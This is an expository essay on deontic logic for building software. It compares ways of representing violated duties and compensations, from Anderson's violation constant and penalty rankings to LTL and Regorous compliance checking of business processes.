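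Robert Kowalski, another member of the team, later considered the Act's prohibitions in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. One of them forbids the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski treats this as an integrity constraint, a condition with which the database must stay consistent. He then eliminates the constraint by adding its content as an extra condition to each rule that allows deprivation. As a result, the program can conclude that the Secretary may deprive someone of citizenship only if the Secretary has made the required finding.

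This is regimentation applied to conclusions. It suits a program that advises the Secretary before a decision, but it is less helpful after an unlawful one. The original constraint would at least show an inconsistency, whereas the rewritten rules only fail to support what the Secretary did. Neither version determines what should happen next. Kowalski suggests that prohibitions in general can be regarded as integrity constraints, but leaves open whether obligations can.

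Kowalski also discusses a provision of the Act under which people do not count as ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom while they are there in breach of the immigration laws. He adds "and not in breach" to every rule that depends on residence. The program still has no deontic operator, but it now has to store violations as facts.

### Anderson's violation constant

Storing violations as facts is also the idea behind a proposal that the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958. He defined obligation using a constant, V, which is true when something bad has happened, or in other words when somebody has violated the rules. With □ for "in every possible world", the definition is

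Op = □(¬p → V)

A proposition p is obligatory if there is a violation, V, in every possible world where p is false, and forbidden if there is a violation in every possible world where p is true, written □(p → V). This appears to reduce "ought" to a flag and an if-statement, as a sceptical programmer would recommend.

A single flag doesn't avoid the paradoxes, however. Meyer and colleagues show that if the ideal worlds are those in which V is false, Anderson's operator is the same as the O of SDL. The error and the warning show what goes wrong:

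1. □(e → V) (an error is a violation)
2. e → □(¬w → V) (if there is an error, a missing warning is a violation)
3. □((¬e ∧ w) → V) (a false alarm is a violation)
4. e (there is an error)
5. □(¬w → V) (from 2 and 4)
6. □(w → V) (from 1 and 3)
7. □V (from 5 and 6)

Line 6 holds because a world with a warning either contains an error, which is a violation by line 1, or doesn't, which makes the warning a false alarm. By line 7, every possible world contains a violation. This contradicts axiom D, which requires at least one world without a violation. Giving up D removes the contradiction, but then the flag is always on, so it is no use for choosing what to do.

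A separate flag for each norm solves this problem. The warning rule becomes □((e ∧ ¬w) → V₂), while V₁ marks the error and V₃ the false alarm. An error with a warning turns on V₁ alone, and an error without one turns on V₁ and V₂. With a single flag, this version of the warning rule would be redundant, because line 1 already makes every error a violation. Meyer and colleagues treat gentle murder the same way, so a brutal murderer commits two offences and a gentle one commits only the first.

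The logic of action that Meyer built on Anderson's idea has a related difficulty. It forbids any action that leads to a state of violation, and Meyer notes in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* that this includes actions that merely leave an earlier violation in place. If a single flag marks all violations, a borrower who has one overdue book is forbidden to return another book on time. One remedy is to use separate flags, which show that the fault lies with the earlier breach. Another is to distinguish actions that create a violation from those that remove one or make no difference.

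Checking only the final state can also make a logic too lenient. Meyer recounts Ron van der Meyden's observation that the original logic permits killing the president and then opening a door if opening the door is permitted after the killing. In a library, keeping a book for a month and then returning it would count as permitted if the return turned the flag off.

### One late book

Meyer and colleagues specify a library with separate flags and two rules. A borrower ought to return a book within three weeks. If the flag for failing to return it is on, the borrower ought to pay a $2 fine. Suppose Ann borrows a book on 2 March, so it is due by the end of 23 March. She returns it on 30 March and pays $2 on 2 April.

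| Date | Event | Is the flag on? | Does Ann owe $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Ann borrows the book | No | No |
| 23 March | The last day for returning it | No | No |
| 24 March | The book is still out | Yes | Yes |
| 30 March | Ann returns the book | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 April | Ann pays $2 | Undecided | Undecided |

A programmer could reasonably reply that none of this needs a logic, and up to 24 March that is right. The code compares two dates to turn the flag on, and an if-statement charges the fine. The result is correct, and no contradiction arises, because the flag is an ordinary fact.

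If returning the book on 30 March turns the flag off, the condition for the fine is no longer true, and Ann escapes the fine by returning the book before she pays. If the flag stays on as a record that she was late, the condition is still true after she pays, and a program that checks it every night will charge her another $2 on 3 April. The usual fix is to charge once, when the flag first comes on, and to store the debt separately. This is easy to code, but it involves a decision about the rule, because it penalizes Ann for becoming late, whereas a daily charge would penalize her for being late.

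The two rules also leave open whether Ann still has to return the book after 23 March. By then she can't return it within the three weeks, so a program that drops duties that can no longer be met would charge her $2 and let her keep the book. Herrestad describes a similar effect in Sergot's 1982 proposal for putting obligations into an ordinary logic program, where a violated obligation disappears because the condition that made it obligatory no longer applies. He points out that in real life people still appeal to violated obligations when they argue about guilt and blame.

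The fine has no deadline, so Ann can put off paying it indefinitely without ever violating the second rule, and no flag for non-payment will come on.

Rules also differ in whether paying a penalty erases the violation. Legalese's *regulative deontics*, part of the documentation for a language for writing legal rules, describes an arrangement in which paying the penalty and the interest leaves things as if the late payment had never happened. One library could treat Ann's $2 payment this way, while another could keep the late return on her record and suspend her after three late returns. Both libraries could run the same if-statement on 24 March, but in June only the first would consider her record clean.

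Deontic logic doesn't settle these questions either, because the library has to decide them. A designer in the 1990s also couldn't simply adopt the standard theory, because according to Herrestad there was no wide agreement on when an obligation follows from the facts and when from other obligations. A competent programmer can record the due date, the return date, the fine and the payment in separate fields, and write ordinary code for each decision.

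By then, though, the program represents what Ann ought to have done separately from what she did, the distinction that concerns Jones and Sergot. According to Herrestad, they accept that a very rudimentary deontic logic is enough for some purposes, and the phrase "in some form or other" is broad enough to include a few well-chosen fields. Their thesis is therefore hard to refute, but also more modest than it sounds. It gives a designer good reason to store duties and facts separately, but much less reason to adopt SDL or any other particular logic for reasoning about them.

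## Duties that arise when a rule is broken

Ann's fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and logicians have found many ways to represent such duties without a contradiction. A builder can treat these proposals as design choices. They differ in what a program stores about a broken rule, which affects what it reports and what it does next. Three small cases bring out most of the differences:

- Ann must return a book by 23 March. If she doesn't, she must pay $2.
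- There must be no fence around the cottage. If there is a fence, it must be white.
- You must meet a friend on Friday, as you promised. If you don't, you must apologise.

SDL goes wrong on all of these examples. Once a fence stands, SDL derives that there ought to be a fence (Of), by the same steps as in gentle murder. This contradicts the rule that there ought not to be one (O¬f). The book and promise examples produce the pragmatic oddity rather than a contradiction. In SDL, for example, Ann ought to return the book on time and also pay the fine for returning it late.

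### One operator for each rule

For duties about states, Meyer and colleagues propose a repair that keeps nearly all of SDL. Each rule gets its own operator (O₁, O₂ and so on), which expresses obligation relative to one "frame of reference". Axiom D still applies inside each frame, so O₂¬a contradicts O₂a but not O₃a.

The promise shows how this works. Let k stand for "you keep your promise" and a for "you apologise", and add the rule that you ought not to apologise if you keep the promise, which gives the example Chisholm's structure. With □ as in Anderson's definition, the rules and their consequences are:

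1. O₁k (premise)
2. □(k → O₂¬a) (premise)
3. □(¬k → O₃a) (premise)
4. ¬k (premise)
5. O₃a (from 3 and 4)
6. O₁O₂¬a (from 1 and 2)

You ought to apologise, as line 5 shows. The duty not to apologise appears only inside O₁, as something that would hold if you had kept your promise, and this logic provides no way to derive it outside O₁. Both conditionals have the same form, and neither follows from the other premises. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because k and a fall under different operators and the logic cannot combine them into a duty to do both.

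The fence example works out less neatly. The rules become O₁¬f and □(f → O₂w), and the logic also contains the fact that white fences are fences, □(w → f). If there is a fence, O₂w follows, and then O₂f. O₂f is consistent with O₁¬f, but there now ought to be no fence in frame 1 and a fence in frame 2. A checker can just report that someone has broken the rule in frame 1, but a planner that turns every obligation into a task gets two incompatible tasks, and the subscripts don't show which matters more.

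### Acts and sequences

Meyer handles duties about actions differently, by adding Anderson's violation constant, V, to dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about what programs do. The formula [α]p means that p holds after every way of performing the action α, so α is forbidden when [α]V is true.

Chisholm's example splits into three versions when actions are ordered in time, because the dependent act can come after the main one, during it or before it. A library fine is an example of the first version. Ann must return the book, and if she doesn't, she must then pay. From these rules it follows in the logic that if Ann doesn't return the book, she is in violation and has a duty to pay, as a librarian would expect.

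In the fence example, the dependent duty concerns how someone performs the forbidden act, and separate flags handle it the same way they handle gentle murder. Building any fence sets V₁, and building one that isn't white also sets V₂.

In Chisholm's own story, the dependent act comes first, since Jones has to call his neighbours to say he is coming before he sets out. Dynamic logic looks forward from an action to its results, so it has no direct way to express "if you go, you must have called first". Meyer and colleagues therefore forbid whole sequences of acts. Jones must not go without calling first, and he must not call and then stay at home. When Jones calls, he hasn't yet broken any rule, so a live monitor can report the call as wrong only once he stays at home.

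The logic also has no formula for the last line of the puzzle, that Jones doesn't go. It describes what would follow from an action but doesn't record that anyone performed it. A program can easily fill this gap with an event log. A harder problem is that flags don't rank outcomes by themselves. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a state with V₁ and V₂ is less ideal than a state with V₁ alone, but if one plan sets V₁ and another sets V₂, the designer still has to decide which is worse.

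### Dates on duties

A programmer would probably first try putting dates on the duties. Ann's duty to return the book on time runs until the end of 23 March, and her duty to pay the fine starts on 24 March. On each date, the program looks for the best of the futures that are still possible. On 10 March, these include one in which Ann returns the book on time and pays nothing. By 24 March, she returns the book late in every remaining future, and in the best of them she also pays the fine. The program therefore never derives a duty both to return the book on time and to pay the fine.

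Adding dates doesn't remove the contradiction in the fence example. Suppose that on 1 May there must be no fence, that on 1 May any fence must be white, and that on 1 May there is a fence. All three sentences have the same date, so the contradiction can be derived as before.

The ban on fences still applies after the owner breaks it. If the owner builds a fence in April and paints it white on 2 May, there is still a forbidden fence on 3 May. A programmer therefore can't remove the contradiction just by noting that the duty to have a white fence began after the ban was broken. A program that drops the ban once the fence is up gives the owner no reason ever to take it down, and a program that keeps the ban has the same contradiction every day. Ann's case is easier because her deadline of 23 March comes only once, and nobody can return the book on time after it has passed.

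Gupta and colleagues give another example that dates cannot solve. In it, there ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be signs. There are dogs. The dogs and the signs are there at the same time, so the breach overlaps with the duty that depends on it. A warning light that must stay on for as long as a fault lasts has the same structure, so the problem is more common in machinery than the fence example might suggest.

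### Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it

Dating the acts does not separate the duties in the apology example, although it looks more promising there because you would meet your friend on Friday and apologise on Saturday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states all the sentences from the standpoint of Monday, when it is already true that you won't keep the promise. Both duties are therefore in force on Monday, so SDL still combines them into O(k ∧ a).

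Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this result the pragmatic oddity. In a passage that van der Torre quotes, they write that in every ideal version of this world you both keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

A program can avoid this by giving each duty a starting date as well as a deadline, so that the duty to apologise begins only when Friday has passed. The program must then wait for the breach itself before applying that duty. Suppose a delivery company's software forecasts on Wednesday that a parcel will miss its Friday slot, and stores the forecast as a fact. The duty to apologise then takes effect while the duty to deliver on Friday is still in force. If a van becomes free, a planner working from both duties delivers the parcel on time and also apologises for delivering it late.

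Checking the rules for contradictions won't reveal this fault, because a person can keep a promise and apologise anyway. Van der Torre uses this point to argue against the popular method of treating contrary-to-duty obligations as conflicts and deleting the less important duty. In the promise case no duties conflict, so the method has nothing to delete. He compares restoring consistency in this way to treating a disease's symptoms. His argument seems right, so a builder with a good method for resolving conflicts still needs something else to handle broken rules.

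### Ranking the outcomes

Van der Torre prefers to rank outcomes, which supplies the degrees of badness that SDL lacks. For the fence, one point for each broken rule is enough:

| Outcome | Ban on fences | Colour rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | Kept | Doesn't apply | 0 |
| White fence | Broken | Kept | 1 |
| Any other fence | Broken | Broken | 2 |

The program computes what ought to be the case by selecting the outcome with the lowest penalty among those compatible with what is fixed. If nothing is fixed, the lowest penalty is 0 and there ought to be no fence. If it is fixed that a fence stands, the outcome with penalty 0 is ruled out. The lowest remaining penalty is 1 rather than 2, and it belongs to the white fence, so the fence ought to be white.

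The two answers are consistent because they are based on different facts. The minimum in the second calculation is still 1, so the owner remains in breach even after doing the best possible thing. Van der Torre similarly describes a violated obligation as still in force but no longer guiding action.

The promise works similarly. The penalty is 0 for keeping it without apologising, 1 for breaking it and apologising, and 2 for breaking it without apologising. Once the promise is broken, the outcome with the lowest penalty includes an apology. The program never recommends keeping the promise and apologising for breaking it.

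The ranking still gives a slightly odd result. When a fence is unavoidable, every top-ranked outcome contains one, so the program can derive that there ought to be a fence. José Carmo and Andrew Jones block this step in their own logic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes at length. They let a conditional duty give rise to an actual duty only if fulfilling it and violating it are both still possible. Here the fence's colour is still open but its existence isn't, so the program should derive only that the fence ought to be white.

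Deciding what to treat as fixed is harder. A planner that treats every present fact as fixed will paint the fence and leave out the option of taking it down. Carmo and Jones distinguish what is fixed given what people have decided from what would be fixed whatever they decided. If the owner refuses to demolish the fence, the ideal obligation is that there be no fence, but the owner's actual obligation is to paint it. For the promise, their logic derives an ideal obligation to keep it and not apologise, and an actual obligation to apologise.

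The encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two kinds of obligation should guide action. It suggests that both obligations are of the same kind but in force at different times. This objection is not very damaging for a builder, since a planner can act on the actual duties and report any departure from the ideal ones. But the builder has to decide whose decisions the planner treats as fixed. A robot that treated its own decision to put up a fence as fixed could release itself from the ban on fences simply by deciding to break it.

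### Goals with a fallback

Abductive logic programming also chooses the best of several outcomes, but it keeps the ranking separate from the rules. The program looks for assumptions, such as actions it could take, that would make all its goals true. These goals are hard constraints, so the designer makes an obligation breakable by writing the fallback into the goal. The fence rules become the goal "no fence or a white fence", with a separate preference for having no fence. Ann's rules become "return the book by 23 March or pay $2", with a preference for returning it.

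Without the preference, the fine is simply a price, and a planner could reasonably keep the book for $2. Languages for checking business processes have an operator that likewise ranks a duty ahead of its compensation.

Keeping goals and preferences apart is useful when finding the best plan would take too long, because a planner can accept the first plan that satisfies the goals and improve it if there is time. The drawback is that a brown fence satisfies neither half of the goal, so a program that has to take a brown fence as given finds no solution. The designer can add a third, worse option, such as a sanction, but has to think of it in advance.

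### Penalties in a solver

Hatschka and colleagues encode the ranking as penalties in an answer set program. For every action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard rules discard any guess in which the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. A guess incurs a norm's penalty if it leaves out the relevant duty.

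For the fence, penalising a missing duty rather than a broken one gives the same numbers as the ranking. If there is no fence, the solver can include the ban with no penalty from the norms. If there is a white fence, it has to leave out the ban, for a penalty of 1, but can include the duty to have a white fence. If the fence is brown, it has to leave out both duties, for a penalty of 2.

The best solution for a brown fence therefore contains no duty about the fence. Only the penalty shows that any rules were broken, and a total of 2 doesn't identify which ones. That may be enough for a planner, but a compliance officer would need the specific rules, so a checker built this way needs a separate flag for each rule.

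Hatschka and colleagues also warn against reading the colour rule as an exception that permits a fence if it is white. Their full example does contain a real exception, for cottages by the sea. The costs show how the colour rule differs from an exception. The last row of the table shows Gupta and colleagues' constraint method applied to the same rules.

| How the designer writes the rules | No fence | White fence | Brown fence |
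|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, and a colour rule for those who break it | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A ban with an exception for white fences | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constraints that lapse on a breach | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Treating a white fence as an exception to the ban gives the right answer if a fence already stands, because the owner still ought to make it white. It goes wrong only when there is no fence yet. The program then treats having no fence and having a white fence as equally acceptable, so a planner is free to build a white one. Tests that cover only existing fences would miss this error.

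So far only the order of the penalties has mattered, so 0, 10 and 500 would have given the same results. Their size matters when penalties from different rules add up. Suppose that painting the fence would mean blocking a public footpath, which carries a penalty of 3. The total penalty is then 4 for a white fence and 2 for a brown one, so the solver leaves the fence brown. Answer set programming also has levels, and a penalty at a higher level outweighs any number of penalties below it. Hatschka and colleagues use levels when one duty always takes priority, and weights when several small duties together can match a large one. Either way, somebody has to decide how bad each breach is, and that may not be in the rulebook.

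### Dropping the broken rule

Gupta and colleagues (2025) regard ranking as unnecessary. In their encoding, the constraint that represents a duty lapses if the program can establish independently that the duty has been breached. This leaves exactly two acceptable worlds in Chisholm's example. In one, Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and in the other he does neither. If the program contains the fact that he doesn't go, only the second world remains, and there is no contradiction.

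This solution works neatly for determining what Jones should do once he has stayed at home, but it is less suitable for deciding whether he should go. If the solver can assume either, it accepts both worlds and doesn't rank the one where he goes as better. Likewise, the program accepts both a white fence and no fence without ranking them, so a planner would need a further preference to choose between them.

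The program also cannot handle a second breach. In their version of gentle murder, only the ban on killing can lapse, so the program has no acceptable world in which Smith kills brutally. Likewise, it can only reject a brown fence, but a checker would need to list two violations.

The designer can let more rules lapse, as Gupta and colleagues do in a longer example about a borrowed car. John must return his friend's car, and he should return it by noon with the battery at about the same level. For each duty, the program has a named failure and a list of causes that can support it. In one test, John falls ill at 8:00 and brings the car back at 14:00. The program accepts the story because illness is a listed cause, and it outputs the failure to return the car by noon. If John were late for no listed reason, nothing would support the named failure, and the program would reject the story as impossible.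 Yet a library or a car-hire company needs to record ordinary lateness. A builder can easily fix this by counting the late return itself as a cause, but has to notice that it is missing from the list.

Piazza and Sabatini, also in 2025, let the designer decide what happens to each broken rule. In their system, a norm is a rule of inference with two lists attached, one of conditions that must hold and one of conclusions that would block it. Their version of Chisholm's paradox concerns a manager who ought to review a budget, ought to submit it if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't. They require every duty to be consistent with the known facts. Before anything is known, the manager ought to review the budget. Once it is known that she doesn't, the system derives only that she ought not to submit it. One can write a derivation that combines the two duties, but the system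 classes it as unsound. This also removes the pragmatic oddity.

In their parking example, however, Piazza and Sabatini don't require the duty to be consistent with the facts, because the fine depends on a duty that has been broken. A driver ought not to double-park, and she must pay a fine if she double-parks when she ought not to. If the system withdrew the duty as soon as she broke it, the fine would no longer follow.

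This difference between the two examples is useful to a builder, though Piazza and Sabatini give it little attention. A planner usually needs to withdraw a duty that nobody can fulfil any more. A program that calculates fines has to keep it, partly so that it doesn't fine an ambulance driver who was never under the duty. A system that does both jobs needs to store the rule and its breach, and let each part of the program determine whether the rule still guides action.

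### An explosion in Carmo and Jones's logic

Carmo and Jones have revised their axioms several times since 1997, and a recent result shows how hard they are to get right. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) proves that once somebody breaks a duty, four of the 1997 axioms make every remaining possibility obligatory. He checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

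In the fence example, there ought to be no fence. The axioms let us weaken this duty to "no fence or a brown fence". They also imply that when circumstances narrow, an obligation still holds if it can still be fulfilled. Once a fence goes up, "no fence or a brown fence" can be fulfilled only by a brown fence, so the fence ought to be brown. The same argument works for green or any other colour. The mail-room robot burns the letter for the same reason, because it still has the duty to mail or burn it after the post office has closed.

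Adding another of the 1997 axioms leaves the system with very few models. Kjos-Hanssen shows that, for a finite set of worlds, at most one world can be forbidden, and the only real duty is to avoid it. The fence rules need at least two bad outcomes, one worse than the other, so the full 1997 system cannot represent them.

The most recent version of the logic, from 2022, has a milder problem. James is taking an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F. Kjos-Hanssen starts from two reasonable assumptions: if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. The argument then runs as follows:

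1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be "A or C", since in those circumstances this amounts to A.
2. If the grade is C or D, it ought to be "A or C", since in those circumstances this amounts to C.
3. So if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. If the grade is B, C or D, "A or C" is still possible, so it still ought to be "A or C".
5. But A is no longer possible, so it ought to be C.

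James has missed an A, and the logic says he ought to get a C, even though he could still get a B.

The theorem applies only to logics that contain the relevant axioms. Step 4 fails in a ranking that assigns penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the grades from A to D. "A or C" was a duty only because A was the best grade, and when A is gone, the remaining grade with the lowest penalty is B. So the proof is no reason to abandon rankings or answer set programs that use penalties.

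A builder can still get the same wrong answer in another way. Suppose a program contains only the two assumptions about grades and adds one penalty point for each broken rule. A grade of B gets one point because it breaks the rule that ranks A above B, while a C gets none because it breaks neither rule. If an A is impossible, the program recommends a C, even though the two rules don't rank B against C.

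The fence rules avoid this because each later rule applies only when the one before it has been broken. The grade rules could be written the same way: the grade ought to be A; if it isn't A, it ought to be B; and if it is neither A nor B, it ought to be C. Counting one point for each breach then gives 0 for an A, 1 for a B, 2 for a C and 3 for anything else, so the program recommends a B when James can no longer get an A.

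## Checking business processes for compliance

A bank opening an account and a telephone company handling a complaint both follow set procedures, and the law attaches duties to many of the steps. A compliance checker compares such procedures with the law. It has to detect a breach, identify which further duties the breach creates, and check whether the firm has made up for it.

### What goes in and what comes out

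The checker's first input is a model of the process, usually a flow chart with boxes for tasks and junctions where the work branches, runs in parallel or loops back. Each route from start to finish is called a trace. Most laws concern more than the order of tasks, so analysts also annotate each task with its effects, such as "the customer has given proof of identity". The checker accumulates these effects along a trace, replacing an earlier effect when a later one contradicts it. The second input is the regulation, which somebody has to translate into formulas or rules.

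Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, call a process fully compliant with an obligation if every trace fulfils it, partially compliant if at least one trace does, and not compliant if none does. Partial compliance may satisfy a firm that trusts its staff to choose the right route, but a firm that wants a guarantee needs full compliance. It also needs to know which rule fails at which task, so that somebody can fix the process.

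A firm can run such checks before it adopts a process, while the process is running, or afterwards on its logs. *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, by Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues, surveyed 79 papers from 2000 to 2015. Of these, 28% dealt with checks at the design stage, 32% with checks at run time and 10% with audits. The rest dealt with a company's internal controls or combined several strategies.

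### Rules about sequences

Many checkers express the regulation in linear temporal logic (LTL). A trace is a sequence of states, and LTL was made for describing sequences. Engineers also already had good tools for it, called model checkers, which test whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. Two of its operators matter here:

- Gp: p is true now and at every later step.
- Fp: p is true now or at some later step.

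In LTL, the rule that every complaint must get a reply becomes G(complaint → F reply), where F means "eventually", not "forbidden" as in SDL. Rules about the order of tasks are just as easy to write. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, reports that two LTL-based checkers, MoBuCom and Compass, mostly handle such rules.

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) objects that norms are soft constraints, and that the law may accept something else as compensation for a breach. He uses a short privacy act to try to show that LTL gets such rules wrong.

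### The privacy act

The act is fictional, but he modelled it on Australian privacy legislation, which contains clauses with the same logical structure. It has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

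The act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap.

A firm without a court order collects personal and medical data at the same time. It then realises its mistake and destroys the personal data without looking at it. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal data but does not make it permitted, so the ban in Section 3 applied and collecting the medical data was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed without hesitation.

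To encode the act, let c stand for "a court order is in force", p for "the firm collects personal data", m for "the firm collects medical data" and d for "the firm destroys the personal data unread". A ban has to hold at every step, so G¬p seems a natural translation of "collecting personal data is forbidden". If permission is the absence of a ban, "collecting personal data is permitted" becomes ¬G¬p, which is equivalent to Fp.

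A direct translation along these lines fails at once. A breach of the first ban would be G¬p ∧ p, which means that the firm never collects personal data and is collecting it now. This is never true, so the defence in Section 2 could never apply. Governatori therefore adds an operator for compensation, written ⊗. The formula ¬p ⊗ d is true if the firm never collects personal data, or if it collects some and destroys it then or later. He also adds conditions to the two bans, so that they don't contradict the permissions. The result is four formulas:

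- N1: ¬c → (¬p ⊗ d). Without a court order, don't collect personal data, or else destroy it.
- N2: c → Fp. With a court order, collecting personal data is permitted.
- N3: G¬p → G¬m. If collecting personal data is forbidden, so is collecting medical data.
- N4: Fp → Fm. If collecting personal data is permitted, so is collecting medical data.

In the firm's case, p and m are true at step 1, d is true at step 2, and c is never true. Reading the formulas from step 1:

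- N1 is true, because the firm collects personal data and later destroys it.
- N2 is true, because there is no court order.
- N3 is true, because G¬p is false. The firm did collect personal data.
- N4 is true, because the firm collects both kinds of data.

All four formulas are also true at every later step, so a model checker passes the firm.

The error is in N3. It was meant to link two bans, but it means that if the firm *never collects* personal data, it never collects medical data. Once the firm breaks the first ban, the "if" part is false and the second ban no longer applies. A firm that collects only medical data fails N3, and it can fix this by illegally collecting personal data as well, if it destroys that data afterwards.

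The encoding is also wrong in other cases. The table compares it with the act. Each formula is evaluated from the start of the run, and any court order is assumed to be in force throughout.

| Court order? | Personal data | Medical data | Under the act | Under N1–N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not collected | Not collected | Lawful | Pass |
| No | Collected, then destroyed | Not collected | Breach, but excused | Fail (N4) |
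| No | Collected, then destroyed | Collected | Unlawful | Pass |
| No | Not collected | Collected | Unlawful | Fail (N3) |
| Yes | Not collected | Not collected | Lawful | Fail (N2) |
| Yes | Collected | Not collected | Lawful | Fail (N4) |
| Yes | Collected | Collected | Lawful | Pass |

Four of the seven verdicts are wrong. In the second row, a firm that has destroyed the personal data and collected no medical records fails the check, but it would have passed if it had collected medical records too. Governatori mentions in a footnote that his formulas make Fp and Fm equivalent and calls this harmless for his purposes, but it would not be harmless in a working checker.

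### A defence of temporal logic

These extra failures make the privacy act weaker evidence against LTL than it first appears. Anyone who tested the encoding on a firm that had a court order but collected nothing would see it fail and look for a better encoding. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, blame the translation for the same reason. N2 and N4 confuse being permitted to do something with eventually doing it.

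Governatori had already conceded much of this. He says he has shown only that one encoding fails, and he agrees that F is a counterintuitive way to express permission. But he argues that if a ban is G¬p and permission is the absence of a ban, F is the natural choice, and that LTL cannot express permissions without it.

Alechina and colleagues manage without permissions. They classify whole runs, using three formulas (slightly simplified here):

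- Fully compliant: G(c ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬m))
- Compliant after compensation: F(¬c ∧ p) ∧ G((¬c ∧ p) → Fd) ∧ G(¬c → ¬m)
- In violation: F(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (p ∧ ¬Fd)))

Every possible run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The firm in Governatori's example collects medical data without a court order, so it satisfies the third formula, which is the right verdict. The formulas also give the right verdict in every other row of the table. LTL can therefore express the act, though this answers only a narrow question.

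A program that watches a process live would still have a problem with Section 2. No finite log can show that Fd is false, since the firm might destroy the data tomorrow. Alechina and colleagues describe a scheme in which a monitor reports a norm as satisfied, violated or inconclusive. If a firm illegally collects personal data and keeps it, the monitor reports "inconclusive" indefinitely, unless the firm also collects medical data. Ann's library fine had the same gap. The remedy in both cases is a time limit, which Alechina and colleagues point out a real law would probably set.

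### When the law changes

The new encoding fixes the paradox with G(¬c → ¬m), which means that medical data is never collected without a court order. But Section 3 refers to whether the collector is permitted to collect personal information, and doesn't mention court orders. Someone has worked out that a court order is the only way to get that permission, and has written the result into the formula by hand.

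Governatori anticipated roughly this repair. One could list all the lawful paths through a process and then construct formulas to fit them, but he thinks this would be useless, because people would already have done the legal reasoning and a check against formulas derived from the process would always succeed. The first objection has some force against Alechina and colleagues, but the second doesn't apply, because they derive their formulas from the act, so any process that breaks the act can fail the check.

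Suppose parliament adds a section that permits hospitals to collect personal information with the patient's written consent. The wording of Section 3 stays the same, but its effect changes, because a hospital with written consent may now collect medical information too. In a language that can express "if collecting personal data is permitted, so is collecting medical data", the analyst adds one rule for consent, and the permission to collect medical data follows. In the LTL version, c appears five times across the three formulas, and the analyst has to change each occurrence to "court order or consent". If the analyst changes only the parts about personal data, the checker will wrongly report hospitals that collect medical information with consent. This mistake is more likely if the two rules are in different statutes, maintained by different people.

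A programmer could avoid most of this by defining a condition called "authorised" and using it in place of c everywhere, so that a new permission needs only one edit. But real permissions have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions, so the definition of "authorised" gradually becomes a set of legal rules that needs its own reasoner. LTL would then handle the timing, and another program would work out who is permitted to do what.

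Replacing LTL doesn't by itself remove the danger. Governatori notes that the paradox is easy to reproduce in SDL and traces it to the definition of permission as truth in at least one acceptable state. If the law accepts a compensated breach, a state containing that breach is acceptable, so the breach counts as permitted. He conjectures that any logic with this definition has a version of the paradox. A program that infers permissions from a list of acceptable outcomes would make the same mistake.

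### Chains of compensation

Regorous, a checker that Governatori describes in his other 2014 paper, keeps permissions, duties and facts separate. Its rules are written in FCL, a language that combines an operator for compensation with rules that stronger rules can override. A rule's conditions can include a permission. In one of his examples, a restaurant that is permitted to sell alcohol must display its licence, and must pay a fine if it doesn't.

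The ⊗ operator can join any number of duties in a chain. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, or failing that pay it with 5% interest within 15 days, or failing that pay it with 10% interest within a month. In the chain

pay in 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% in 15 days ⊗ pay with 10% in a month

each duty comes into force only when the customer has broken the one before. A customer who pays with 5% interest on day 12 has broken the first duty and compensated for the breach. A customer who misses all three deadlines has a breach that nothing compensates.

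Regorous generates the traces of a process and goes through each of them task by task. At every task it does the following:

1. It updates the facts with the effects of the task.
2. It asks a rule engine which duties come into force, given those facts.
3. It adds these to the duties carried over from earlier tasks.
4. It marks each duty as fulfilled, violated or still pending, and looks for compensation for any violation.

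Applied to the privacy act, this procedure gives the lawyers' answer.

| Step | Facts | Duties in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No court order; the firm collects both kinds of data | Don't collect personal data; don't collect medical data | Two breaches |
| 2 | The firm destroys the personal data | As before, and destroy the personal data | The first breach is compensated, the second is not |

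The first ban stays in force after the firm breaks it, because it is an entry in the list of duties and doesn't depend on what the firm does. The medical ban therefore stays in force too. Jones and Sergot argued for this separation of duties from facts, and it requires very little logic.

Under Governatori's definition of compliance, a compensation may itself be violated and compensated, so a customer who always pays at the last moment with 10% interest counts as compliant. He mentions a stricter version that doesn't allow this. His paper also uses "weakly compliant" in two ways. A trace is weakly compliant if every breach in it has been compensated, while a process is weakly compliant if at least one of its traces is compliant. A manager who saw only the label couldn't tell whether the firm always compensates for its breaches or merely has at least one compliant way of working. Reporting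 breaches and compensations separately would be safer.

### Regorous and the telephone company

Governatori tested Regorous in May and June 2012 on the complaint-handling section of a new Australian code for telecommunications companies. Analysts translated about 100 clauses by hand into 176 rules, 33 of which define terms. The partner company had no formal models of its processes, so its staff worked with the researchers to draw them.

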